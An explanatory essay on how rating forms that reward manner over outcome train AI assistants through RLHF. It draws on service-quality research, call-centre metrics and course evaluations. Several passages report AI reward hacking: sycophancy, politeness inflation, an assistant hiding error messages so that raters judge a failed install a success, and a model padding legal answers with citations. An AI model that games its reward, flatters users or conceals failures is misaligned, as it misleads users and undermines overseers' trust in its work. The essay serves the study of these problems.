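# Rating forms that score manner but not outcome, and what they train AI assistants to do

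## What a rating form can record and how ratings become training

Companies that build AI assistants collect ratings from users and paid raters, and train new versions on many of those ratings. For example, a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that a kettle arrived broken. The assistant replies within seconds, apologizes and says that a refund is on its way. When the chat closes, a form appears with a scale from 1 to 5. The customer picks 5, but the refund never comes.

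The 5 is an honest rating of the *manner* of the exchange, which is how the assistant conducted it, including its tone, warmth, fluency, politeness and apparent confidence. The *outcome* is what the exchange achieved for the person, such as a solved problem, a sound decision or true information, and here it achieved nothing. The marketing scholar Christian Grönroos drew a similar distinction for services in general. A *rating form* is any interface that collects a judgment, from a thumbs button to a page of scored criteria.

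### How an outcome goes missing from a form

A rating form can fail to record an outcome in three ways, and the most obvious is that no question covers it. A form with the single item "How was your chat today?" has no question about whether the customer got a refund. Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes ChatGPT's form in May 2023, which had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a text box, and checkboxes based on the idea that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Users who asked for a second version of a reply could also mark it as better, the same or worse. Users could type in the text box that last week's advice had failed, but Cooper and Zafiroglu, who surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, concluded that the design encourages simple, frequent comments on how the model performed.

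Another problem is that customers may rate a chat before they know the outcome. Suppose the shop also asks "Did we solve your problem?" as the chat closes. A customer who has just read that a refund is coming will probably tick yes, but the bank transfer takes days. Medical or career advice may take months to prove good or bad.

Finally, people may be asked the right question at the right time and still be unable to answer it. A user who asks for a summary of a web page, for example, may never open the page. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this case, in which the user rates ChatGPT's reply without seeing the online material it read. Asking later does not always help, because users never discover some errors.

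Most people give no rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analyzed the logs of a coding assistant used inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. The rate varies by product. Users of a public chatbot in 2022 gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

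A low response rate can skew ratings if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and there is reason to think they may. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that users who click a thumb are a self-selected group and that the chats they rate may differ from typical ones. *Working with AI* (2025) raises the same concern about Microsoft's Copilot, since people who do some kinds of task may be harsher critics. The study therefore used a language model to judge separately whether the assistant had completed each user's task.

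The distortion can be large. If half of 1,000 chats please the customer, and 6% of pleased customers answer the form but only 2% of displeased ones do, the form collects 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones. That is 75% approval for a service that pleases half its customers. The customer with the broken kettle, who finds out a week later, probably can no longer fill in the form.

### From ratings to behavior

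The standard way to turn ratings into behavior is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer first has the assistant write two responses to a prompt and records which one a person prefers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also contribute to the training reward, as they did in a 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of this feedback concerns outcomes. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false statements, together with further comparisons, to make GPT-4 invent facts less often than its predecessor.

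Human ratings are too slow and expensive to score every response during training, so the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and predicts how people would rate it. Its output is a single number, r. To connect that number to people's choices, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, given here in the form that appears in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025):

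P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The next step is policy training. The *policy* is the assistant itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the algorithm maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved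 from the old ones.

Even with the penalty, small differences in reward can greatly change how likely the assistant is to give each response. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 150. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the trained assistant.

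*Best-of-N sampling* uses the reward model without training the policy. The assistant writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If sixteen responses differ mostly in warmth, and the reward model has learned to score warmer responses higher, the user sees the warmest one.

None of these steps can add information that the ratings lacked. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average training loss for this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)), which is lowest where σ(d) = p. So p alone determines the gap that the reward model should learn. If A and B both promise a refund but only A's promise is true, raters who cannot check will choose by wording. Whether the money arrived then has no effect on p, or therefore on d.

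A reward model can still learn visible signs that tend to go with a good outcome. If real refunds usually come with a reference number, raters may favor replies that contain one, and the reward model will learn to score those replies higher. The assistant can then get the reward by producing a reference number, whether or not it issued a refund.

Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this. When raters see only part of what happened, and training treats their ratings as if they had seen everything, RLHF favors the policy whose results look best to the raters. In their example, an assistant installs software and can discard error messages. A rater who assumes that a log without errors means success will prefer a run where the assistant hid a failure to one where the failure is visible.

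An *impression-based signal* is any reward computed from how someone judged the interaction. An *outcome-based signal* comes from checking what the assistant achieved, such as by looking at the shop's payment records.

### What happens when a form overweights manner

Economists studied this problem in human workers first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. The model supports critics of paying teachers by test scores, who had argued that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking and more on the narrow skills tested. It also covers a contractor who remodels a house. The employer can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, so in this case manner is neglected. Because the burden of the work on the contractor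 depends only on total effort, a bonus for punctuality draws all effort away from the unmeasured duties. If those duties are essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this lesson to AI rewards. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, later proved a version for AI training. When effort is limited and the reward covers only some qualities of the output, the uncovered qualities never get more effort than the designer would choose. If all qualities respond to effort in the same way, the uncovered ones get less.

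In a toy example, an assistant has ten units of effort per conversation and spends a on manner and b on outcome, so a + b = 10. Manner is M = √a and outcome is O = √b, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The true value to the customer is 0.2M + 0.8O. The score on the form is wM + (1 − w)O, where w is the weight given to manner.

Training shifts effort to wherever an extra unit raises the score most. It stops when an extra unit of a or b would raise the score equally, which happens when w/(2√a) = (1 − w)/(2√b), or equivalently a/b = (w/(1 − w))².

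| Weight of manner on the form (w) | Effort on manner (a) | Effort on outcome (b) | Score on that form | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 9.41 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.88 | 0.12 | 2.86 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 3.16 | 0.63 |

At w = 0.2 the form has the customer's own weights, and training produces 2.61, the most value possible from ten units of effort. Equal weights reduce that value by about 14%. At w = 0.9 roughly two thirds of it is lost, because effort is divided according to the square of the weights, so a ratio of nine to one on the form becomes eighty-one to one in effort. The developer would not notice the loss from the scores. On the w = 0.9 form, the policy that training produces scores 2.86 and the most valuable policy scores 1.00, so anyone who compared the two on that form would reject the better one.

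The bottom row, where outcome has no weight and gets no effort, is a simple case of a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). If resources are limited and the objective leaves out something people care about, any optimization that converges ends with the omitted thing at its minimum.

This argument assumes that the assistant has a fixed amount of effort to divide between manner and outcome. If good manners took no effort, or if a courteous question about the kettle also helped the assistant find the right order, rewarding manner would do no harm and might help. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. When effort on one duty makes the other easier, the case for paying for the measurable duty gets stronger. It is also unclear what "effort" means for a language model. It could mean the length of the response, the computation per reply or the limited amount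 of training.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) clearly demonstrates the effect of rewarding length. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on counts of case citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. Replies were limited to 256 tokens (pieces of words) and had to end with the answer. The reward kept increasing for lengths beyond that limit, so replies grew until they were cut off before the answer. The share of replies with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy from 50% to 7.2%.

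The trained model answered roughly 35 of the test questions and got 65.7% of those right, compared with 55.6% before training. That is too small a sample to show that its legal ability survived, but it suggests that lost ability was not the main cause. Sahoo and Shenk did not rerun the test with a higher limit, so they can't rule out that the model also learned to avoid committing itself. No human rated anything in this experiment; the formula stood in for a reader who is impressed by citations and long words.

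### Why a good measure stops being one

A manner-heavy form can appear accurate before anyone trains an assistant on it. Suppose assistants all split their effort evenly but differ in how much they have, from two units to ten. Then M equals O in every conversation, so the form's score equals the true value whatever w is, and an analyst who compared ratings with refunds would find a perfect correlation. If the ten-unit assistant is then trained on the w = 0.9 form, its score rises from 2.24 to 2.86 while the true value falls from 2.24 to 0.91. The correlation came from differences in total effort, but training changed how the assistant split its effort.

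This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

The corresponding failure in AI training is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to stand for. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a stricter definition that fits the toy example exactly. The measure must correlate with true value under some ordinary, untrained behavior, and optimizing the measure must leave true value lower than that behavior did. The first condition is needed because nobody would call it hacking if a reward unrelated to the goal led to bad results.

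*Sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice, is the form of reward hacking closest to the kettle case. Wang and Huang derive it from their model. If raters have trouble telling a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward gives user satisfaction more weight than the designer would, and the assistant learns to put too much effort into pleasing users. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy and "politeness inflation" among the surface traits that training amplifies because they are easier to produce than better work.

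Optimizing an imperfect measure is not always harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the mildest case, in which the measured reward is the true reward plus well-behaved random noise. Strong selection then favors lucky noise as well as real quality, so true reward rises less than measured reward, but it keeps rising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows, however, that as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme quality, further optimization first stops helping and then starts to hurt.

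Gao and colleagues also measured the effect, using one large "gold" reward model in place of human raters because human labels are expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized against the smaller models, with up to 60,000 samples per prompt for best-of-N. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They found that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the limit on optimization isn't the tighter constraint. By that rule, doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion. In both experiments, though, the gold model that defined true value also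 supplied the labels, so the raters could in effect see everything that mattered. A form that leaves out the refund adds a different kind of error, which more ratings on the same form do not reduce.

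## Customer surveys, first-contact resolution and course evaluations

Service researchers debated what to include on rating forms decades before anyone trained an AI assistant on one. Grönroos (1984), in *A Service Quality Model and its Marketing Implications*, divided service quality into *technical quality*, what the customer gets, and *functional quality*, how the customer gets it. For a bank loan, technical quality includes the interest rate and functional quality includes the clerk's courtesy. These correspond closely to outcome and manner, although functional quality also covers practical matters such as waiting times.

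Grönroos tested the model on business executives and concluded that functional quality is a very important part of how people perceive a service. One reason is that customers often can't judge anything else. Kang and James (2004), in *Service quality dimensions*, give the example of health care. Patients may be unable to assess a doctor's competence or even the immediate results of a treatment, so they probably rely on signs such as empathy. Grönroos's model also includes the company's image. Customers forgive small mistakes by a firm with a good image and judge the same mistakes more harshly when the image is bad.

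### SERVQUAL and the missing result

The best-known questionnaire in this field is SERVQUAL, which the marketing researchers Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry published in 1988. It has 22 statements on five dimensions. Customers rate each statement twice on a seven-point scale, once for what they expect of an excellent company and once for the company in question. The score is the difference between the two ratings.

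| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Tangibles | Premises, equipment, appearance of staff | The company has up-to-date equipment |
| Reliability | Keeping promises, accuracy | The company does things by the time it promised |
| Responsiveness | Willingness to help, speed | Employees give prompt service |
| Assurance | Courtesy, knowledge, trustworthiness | Employees are polite |
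| Empathy | Care and individual attention | The company gives customers individual attention |

SERVQUAL's developers originally described service quality as having both a process and an outcome. But as Kang and James point out, the questionnaire has no measure of technical quality. Francis Buttle's 1996 review lists this among the main criticisms of SERVQUAL. A 1991 revision has customers rate whether the company shows a sincere interest in solving their problem, which a company can do without solving it.

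The criticism goes a little too far. A customer whose refund never came could give the shop a low score for reliability, and the developers argued in 1991 that reliability is mostly about outcome. But the reliability statements cover whether a company kept its promises and made no errors, so a restaurant that always served bad food on time would still score well on them.

In 1993, Richard and Allaway used home delivery from Domino's Pizza to test how much SERVQUAL's omission of outcomes matters. As Buttle describes the study, they adapted SERVQUAL's 22 statements about process and added six about the pizza itself, such as whether it was delicious and had generous toppings. The 22 process statements explained 45% of the variation in customers' choices, and adding the six outcome statements raised this to 71.5%. Extra questions always raise this percentage somewhat, but the increase was far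 larger than chance would produce.

The outcome is easy to judge with pizza, because anyone who eats one knows within minutes whether it was good. Kang and James chose mobile phone service for a similar reason. They surveyed 464 customers of two Korean companies and wrote three outcome questions themselves because no established ones existed. They found that Grönroos's model described service quality better than questions about service delivery alone. Neither study shows that outcome questions would work for services such as medical treatment.

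### Satisfaction scores and resolution rates

Most companies use a much shorter survey than SERVQUAL. A *customer satisfaction score* (CSAT) usually comes from one question, answered on a short scale after a contact. With only one question, each customer decides how much weight to give manner and outcome. GSA (2019), the federal agency for shared services, advises US government contact centers to use a scale from 1 to 5 and aim for a 4 or 5 on 90% of interactions.

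*First-contact resolution* (FCR), the share of customer problems solved in the first contact, is meant to measure only the outcome. Companies now publish similar resolution rates for AI service agents. The exact definition varies. In *The Link Between Customer Satisfaction and First Contact Resolution*, ICMI, a trade body for contact centers, doesn't count a call as resolved on first contact if staff escalate it or have to call the customer back, but it does count an email that the company resolves within one business hour.

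Companies measure FCR in three main ways, and each leaves room to raise the figure without solving more problems.

| Measure | What counts as resolved | Failures it leaves out | How to inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | The agent ticks a box when the contact ends | Anything that goes wrong afterwards | Tick the box more readily |
| Customer's answer | The customer says yes in a survey | Failures the customer hasn't discovered, and those of people who don't answer | Send the survey mainly to customers who seem pleased, or before a promised action is due |
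| No repeat contact | The same customer doesn't contact the company again within a set period | Customers who give up, go to a competitor or come back later | Shorten the period, or make the company harder to reach |

The count of "first" contacts is also unreliable. DestinationCRM (2012), a trade publication, notes that an agent is unlikely to know that a caller has already tried the company's website. If the website didn't solve the problem but the call did, the agent will record a first-contact resolution for the customer's second attempt.

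Repeat contacts can also be hard to recognize. In *Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics*, Orellana, Magga and colleagues (2024) studied about 214,000 calls to LATAM Airlines regarding flight changes. People often call the airline back from a different phone or have a relative call for them, so the researchers grouped customers who shared phone numbers and treated a call from anyone in the group within 24 hours as a repeat. At the end of some calls, customers gave a satisfaction score from 0 to 5 and said whether the agent had solved their problem.

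Of the surveyed customers who called back within a day, 43% had given the top score and 48% had said their problem was solved. But most surveyed customers gave good ratings and didn't call back. In the same data, 18% of those who said "solved" called again within a day, compared with 40% of those who said "not solved". A customer's answer therefore helps predict whether they will call again, but "solved" is far from a guarantee that they won't. Some repeat calls must have been about new problems, since a passenger can change a flight twice.

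The satisfaction score predicted repeat calls about as well. Callers who gave a 5 called back 18% of the time, and those who gave a 0 called back 37% of the time. In this setting, asking directly about resolution did little to improve the prediction.

The larger problem was that the survey disproportionately left out the calls most likely to have failed. About 25% of callers with a survey score called back within a day, compared with about 45% of those without one. Dropped calls may explain part of the gap, since a caller who gets cut off can't take a survey and has good reason to call again.

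Orellana and colleagues also tried to estimate the causal effect of solving a problem. An angry customer may give bad ratings and call back whatever the agent does, which can distort a simple comparison. But the airline sends each call to the next free agent, so within any 20-minute period, chance largely determines which agent a caller gets. For each call, the researchers averaged the ratings from that agent's other calls, then examined whether callers who got a better-rated agent called back less often.

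By this method, changing a customer's answer from "not solved" to "solved" cut the probability of a repeat call by 68%, compared with 21% in an ordinary regression. One plausible reason for the difference is that a single answer depends heavily on the customer's mood, and averaging over an agent's calls removes much of that noise.

The estimate assumes that better-rated agents reduce repeat calls only by solving more problems. But an agent who is good at reassuring people could also reduce them without solving more problems. Reassured customers may say their problem is solved and wait longer before calling again, even if nothing has changed. If only repeat calls within 24 hours are counted, many of these customers' first calls would be recorded as successes.

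### How much satisfaction depends on resolution

Peer-reviewed studies generally find that FCR is related to satisfaction, which it would not be if customers rated only manner, but the relationship is weaker than FCR's popularity in the industry would suggest. *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the call center* (Feinberg, Kim and colleagues, 2000) compared satisfaction with many of the statistics that call centers collect. Only two had a significant effect, and both effects were weak. They were the share of calls closed on first contact and abandonment, which is when callers hang up before anyone answers. *Operational determinants of caller satisfaction in the banking/financial services call center* (Feinberg, Hokama and colleagues, 2002) found no significant effect for either at banks.

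Those two studies had a serious weakness. Their satisfaction figures came from the call centers' managers, not from customers, according to Joia and Oliveira (2010) in *Call Center Key Performance Indicators and Customer Satisfaction*. Joia and Oliveira instead used 6,616 telephone interviews with business customers of two Brazilian phone companies, conducted about seven days after each customer's call. They averaged the answers by day and compared the averages with 13 statistics from the call centers' records.

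Recorded first-contact resolution (FCR) was the best predictor of satisfaction, but it explained only 9.4% of the day-to-day variation. A rise in FCR from 70% to 80% would go with an estimated increase of about 0.1 on a ten-point satisfaction scale. The link may look weak partly because the FCR figures are inaccurate. If agents mark unsolved problems as solved, resolution will seem to matter less than it does, even to customers who care only about results.

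Joia and Oliveira then added questions about how customers felt. Customers' ratings of the time the call took explained about 67% of the variation in satisfaction, but the recorded talk time had no significant effect. Their ratings of how well the call center handled the request explained only another 0.5%.

The statistical method picks the strongest predictor first and assigns it all the explanatory power it shares with the others. Customers who were happy with the resolution probably also rated the time more generously, and that overlap is counted under time, so the result doesn't show that customers care 130 times as much about time as about resolution. Customers also gave both ratings in the same interview as the overall score, so a general good or bad impression could have influenced all three. The contrast between perceived and actual time is more informative, because it suggests that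 the ratings reflected customers' impressions more than the actual time.

*Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 170,000 support chats in a project with Samsung. The mood of the conversation predicted satisfaction better than its length, the time of day or the speed of replies. But a customer whose television has just started working again is likely to sound cheerful, so mood may partly reflect the outcome.

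Customers can be upset about a broken product and still be satisfied with the help they get. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) studied 70,000 support conversations and compared two automatic readings of each with the customer's own rating. A model's estimate of the customer's satisfaction correlated with the rating at 0.47, while a reading of emotional tone correlated at 0.36. The tone reading often marked a conversation as negative when the customer later rated it favorably.

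Each method found only about three in ten of the unhappy customers, who gave about 9% of the ratings. The satisfaction estimate agreed with customers 91% of the time on whether the contact had gone well or badly, but assuming that every customer was pleased would have been right about as often.

One response is to score the outcome separately. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a language model reads customer-care conversations and estimates the customer's overall satisfaction and their satisfaction with the outcome as two numbers. The model is instructed to give a high outcome score when a curt agent fully solves the problem, and to leave that score empty if the conversation contains no outcome yet. But the model sees only the conversation, so it couldn't distinguish a refund that arrived from one that an agent only promised.

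### Effort and delight

In a 2010 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers*, Matthew Dixon, Karen Freeman and Nicholas Toman proposed asking customers how much work they had to do to get a problem solved. They surveyed more than 75,000 people who had contacted a company by phone or used its self-service channels. Customers whose expectations were exceeded were only marginally more loyal than those whose expectations were met. Loyalty depended more on how much work customers had to do, such as calling again, repeating information or switching from the website to the phone.

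The article therefore recommended a *customer effort score*, in which customers rate from 1 to 5 how much effort they had to make. The score predicted loyalty better than CSAT did. Of customers who reported low effort, 94% said they would buy from the company again, whereas 20% of satisfied customers said they intended to leave and 28% of dissatisfied ones said they intended to stay.

These are statements of intention, not records of what customers later bought, and the three writers worked for a firm that advised companies on customer service. Their argument is still useful because customers can accurately report their own effort, such as having called three times, without any expertise. The writers also estimated that 22% of repeat calls came from a problem related to the original one, even when the agent had dealt with the original properly. A company that tracked only whether it had answered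 each question would miss those related problems.

However, an interaction that takes little effort can still have a bad outcome. The customer with the broken kettle would have given the chat an excellent effort score on the day, because the effort would have come later.

### Professors, ratings and later grades

The strongest evidence that good ratings can accompany worse later results comes from teaching. Students usually rate a course in its last few weeks, before they get their final grades and long before they know whether it prepared them for the next one. Comparing professors is normally difficult because students choose their courses and professors set and grade their own exams. Carrell and West (2010) avoided most of these problems in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the US Air Force Academy.

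The academy requires every cadet to take about 30 core courses, and its registrar assigns cadets at random to classes of about 20. All professors who teach a given course use the same syllabus and exams. In mathematics they also share the grading, so one professor marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2. A lenient professor therefore can't raise the grades of just one class. After introductory calculus, cadets must take further courses that depend on it, including more calculus, physics and aeronautics, even if they plan to major in the humanities.

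Carrell and West used records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. They estimated how much better or worse each introductory calculus professor's students did than other students, both in that course and in the later courses, under different professors. They adjusted both estimates for students' earlier test scores and other characteristics, then compared them with the professor's average ratings.

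| Rating item | Effect on grades in the same course | Effect on grades in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organized instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of questions and problems raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Knowledge of course material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

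The numbers are differences in professors' effects, in standard deviations across professors, associated with one extra point on the rating. Every item was positively related to grades in the same course and negatively related to later grades. Professors' ranking by helpfulness to learning correlated at 0.36 with their ranking by immediate effect and at −0.31 with their ranking by later effect. The professor who ranked last for later grades ranked sixth on student ratings.

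The form did include questions about the outcome. Students rated how much they had learned, and their answers matched their exam results reasonably well. But they couldn't yet see how they would do in aeronautics a year later, and another question about learning would not have changed that.

More experienced professors showed the same reversal. Students of professors who had taught for over three years did worse in introductory calculus than students of newer ones, but better in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may have stuck closely to the material on the exam, which all professors saw in advance, while experienced ones taught a broader understanding. They also suggest that students who got a disappointing grade may simply have worked harder afterwards. In that case, low ratings would not mean that students had overlooked good teaching.

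The effects were small. A one-point difference in the rating for amount learned went with a difference of roughly a quarter of a percentage point in later marks. The evidence for a reversal is also weaker than the table suggests. Three of the six negative results were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the other three only at the 10% level. When Carrell and West directly estimated how a professor's immediate and later effects vary together, the result was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

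Random assignment makes the estimates of professors' effects on grades credible, but the ratings weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't show what would happen if professors started working to raise their scores. In their summary of an earlier version, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is the safer conclusion. A high rating did not indicate that a professor had prepared students well for later courses, and in calculus it may have indicated the opposite.

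### What the wider research on course ratings found

Many other studies have compared ratings with exam results in the same course. Researchers usually choose a course with several classes that share an exam, then check whether the classes that rated their instructor highly also did well. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which researchers and university handbooks cited for decades as proof that students can recognize good teaching.

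Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argued that this figure came largely from small studies, some with as few as five classes. With five classes, a correlation has to be about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Published small studies therefore tend to have very high correlations, including several above 0.9. When Uttl and colleagues corrected for this, the average in Cohen's data fell to 0.27, and in a later analysis by Kenneth Feldman, the correlation between ratings of an instructor's preparation and student achievement fell from 0.57 to 0.05.

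They then assembled their own set of 97 studies. The average correlation, weighted toward larger studies, was 0.23, and the correction for small studies reduced it to between 0.08 and 0.12. Student ability could explain some of the remaining correlation, since abler students do better on exams and might also give different ratings. In the 34 studies that adjusted for ability or prior knowledge, the corrected estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. Uttl and colleagues concluded that universities focused on learning may want to stop using student ratings to measure teaching.

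The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, called the analysis convincing. A commentary on the education site downes.ca objected that failing to find a correlation doesn't show that none exists, that the analysis left out online rating sites, and that test scores are a narrow definition of learning. The last point applies to almost all of this research, because Uttl and colleagues admitted only studies with an objective measure of learning, which in practice meant exams and grades.

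The objection about failing to find a correlation is also partly right. The main corrected estimate across all 97 studies was 0.12, with a margin of error that excluded zero, so the subtitle's claim that ratings and learning "are not related" depends on the smaller group of studies that adjusted for ability.

The possible correlation also has an upper limit. By Carrell and West's estimates, a professor's lasting effect accounts for only about 4% of the differences in average exam results between classes of 20, after adjusting for students' backgrounds. The rest comes from the particular students and other features of the class. Even a form that measured the professor's effect perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.21 with the results of a single class. A correlation of 0.1 could come from a moderately informative form or from one that reflects little more than how much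 students liked the course. Averaging over several classes per professor would make the two easier to distinguish. With seven classes each, roughly the average in Carrell and West's data, the limit rises to about 0.5.

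## What rubrics for preference data ask raters to score

Customers and students rate their own experiences, but much of the data for training AI assistants comes from paid raters who judge replies to other people's problems. A rater who compares two replies about a broken kettle doesn't own the kettle, so at best they can judge whether the information is true and whether the advice would work. The same is true of AI graders, which are language models that score replies according to written instructions.

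Developers mainly use three kinds of form to collect preference data: a single overall judgment, scores for several attributes, and a checklist written for each prompt.

### A single overall judgment

OpenAI used the simplest design for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine replies to the same prompt. The instructions described a good reply as helpful, truthful and harmless. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them. Raters prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They also marked specific faults, such as invented facts, but the reward model learned only from the rankings, which don't record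 why one reply beat another.

Other single-judgment forms give even less guidance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers imagine they had sent the prompt and score each reply from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested a similar form for an AI grader, which rated overall quality from 1 to 10. The only guidance it received was that 1 meant very poor and 10 meant excellent.

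To find out what affects such scores, Hosking and colleagues had a different group of crowdworkers check the same 900 texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less. A reward model trained on these scores would therefore penalize such refusals more than inaccuracies.

### Scores for separate attributes

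NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets score different qualities of a reply separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), contractors scored 37,120 replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, because NVIDIA had found that some replies resulting from its work with an earlier dataset were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. Each score is a whole number from 0 to 4, according to *ORBIT* (2026), a later study that used the dataset.

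A rater can score coherence, complexity and verbosity by reading the reply. Scoring correctness requires knowing or looking up the facts, and scoring helpfulness requires knowing what the user wanted. Neither end of the complexity and verbosity scales is inherently better, so the developer has to decide how much of each to reward.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness scores, up from 0.85 in the first version of the dataset. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.50, complexity at 0.18 and verbosity at 0.06. The 0.94 correlation is encouraging if raters checked the facts and then decided how helpful the reply was, but it would also appear if raters liked a reply and then assumed it was correct.

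### Checklists written for each prompt

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate checklist for each conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test for Chinese medicine and health care, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides whether the reply meets each one, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the highest possible total. Negative scores count as zero.

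*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows part of a checklist for a hemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. A reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences, 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor and 7 for mentioning fluids. It loses 10 if it never tells the user to call emergency help. The reply tested in the paper mentioned fluids but gave no specific dose of clotting factor and never told the user to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3, which counts as zero.

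Few of HealthBench's criteria are explicitly about manner. Communication quality accounts for 8% of them, compared with 39% for completeness and 33% for accuracy, according to the documentation for Inspect Evals' open-source version of the test. The same page reports that physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, while models from April 2025 scored 0.49. Some of the physicians' advice may have been worse, but a long checklist also favors long replies, which busy doctors may not write.

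Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the checklists. From a question and a reference answer, the model produced 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, so the grader needs no medical knowledge to score that criterion.

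| Form | Item | What it concerns | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgment | Which reply is better | Manner and outcome, in whatever mix the rater chooses | Everything that matters to the user |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | Both | What the user wanted and whether the reply would achieve it |
| HelpSteer | Correctness | Outcome | The facts |
| HelpSteer | Coherence, complexity, verbosity | Manner | Only the text |
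| HealthBench | Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | Outcome, and how prominent the advice is | Only the text |
| HealthBench | Communication quality | Manner | The text and who the user is |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours | Outcome | Only the text |

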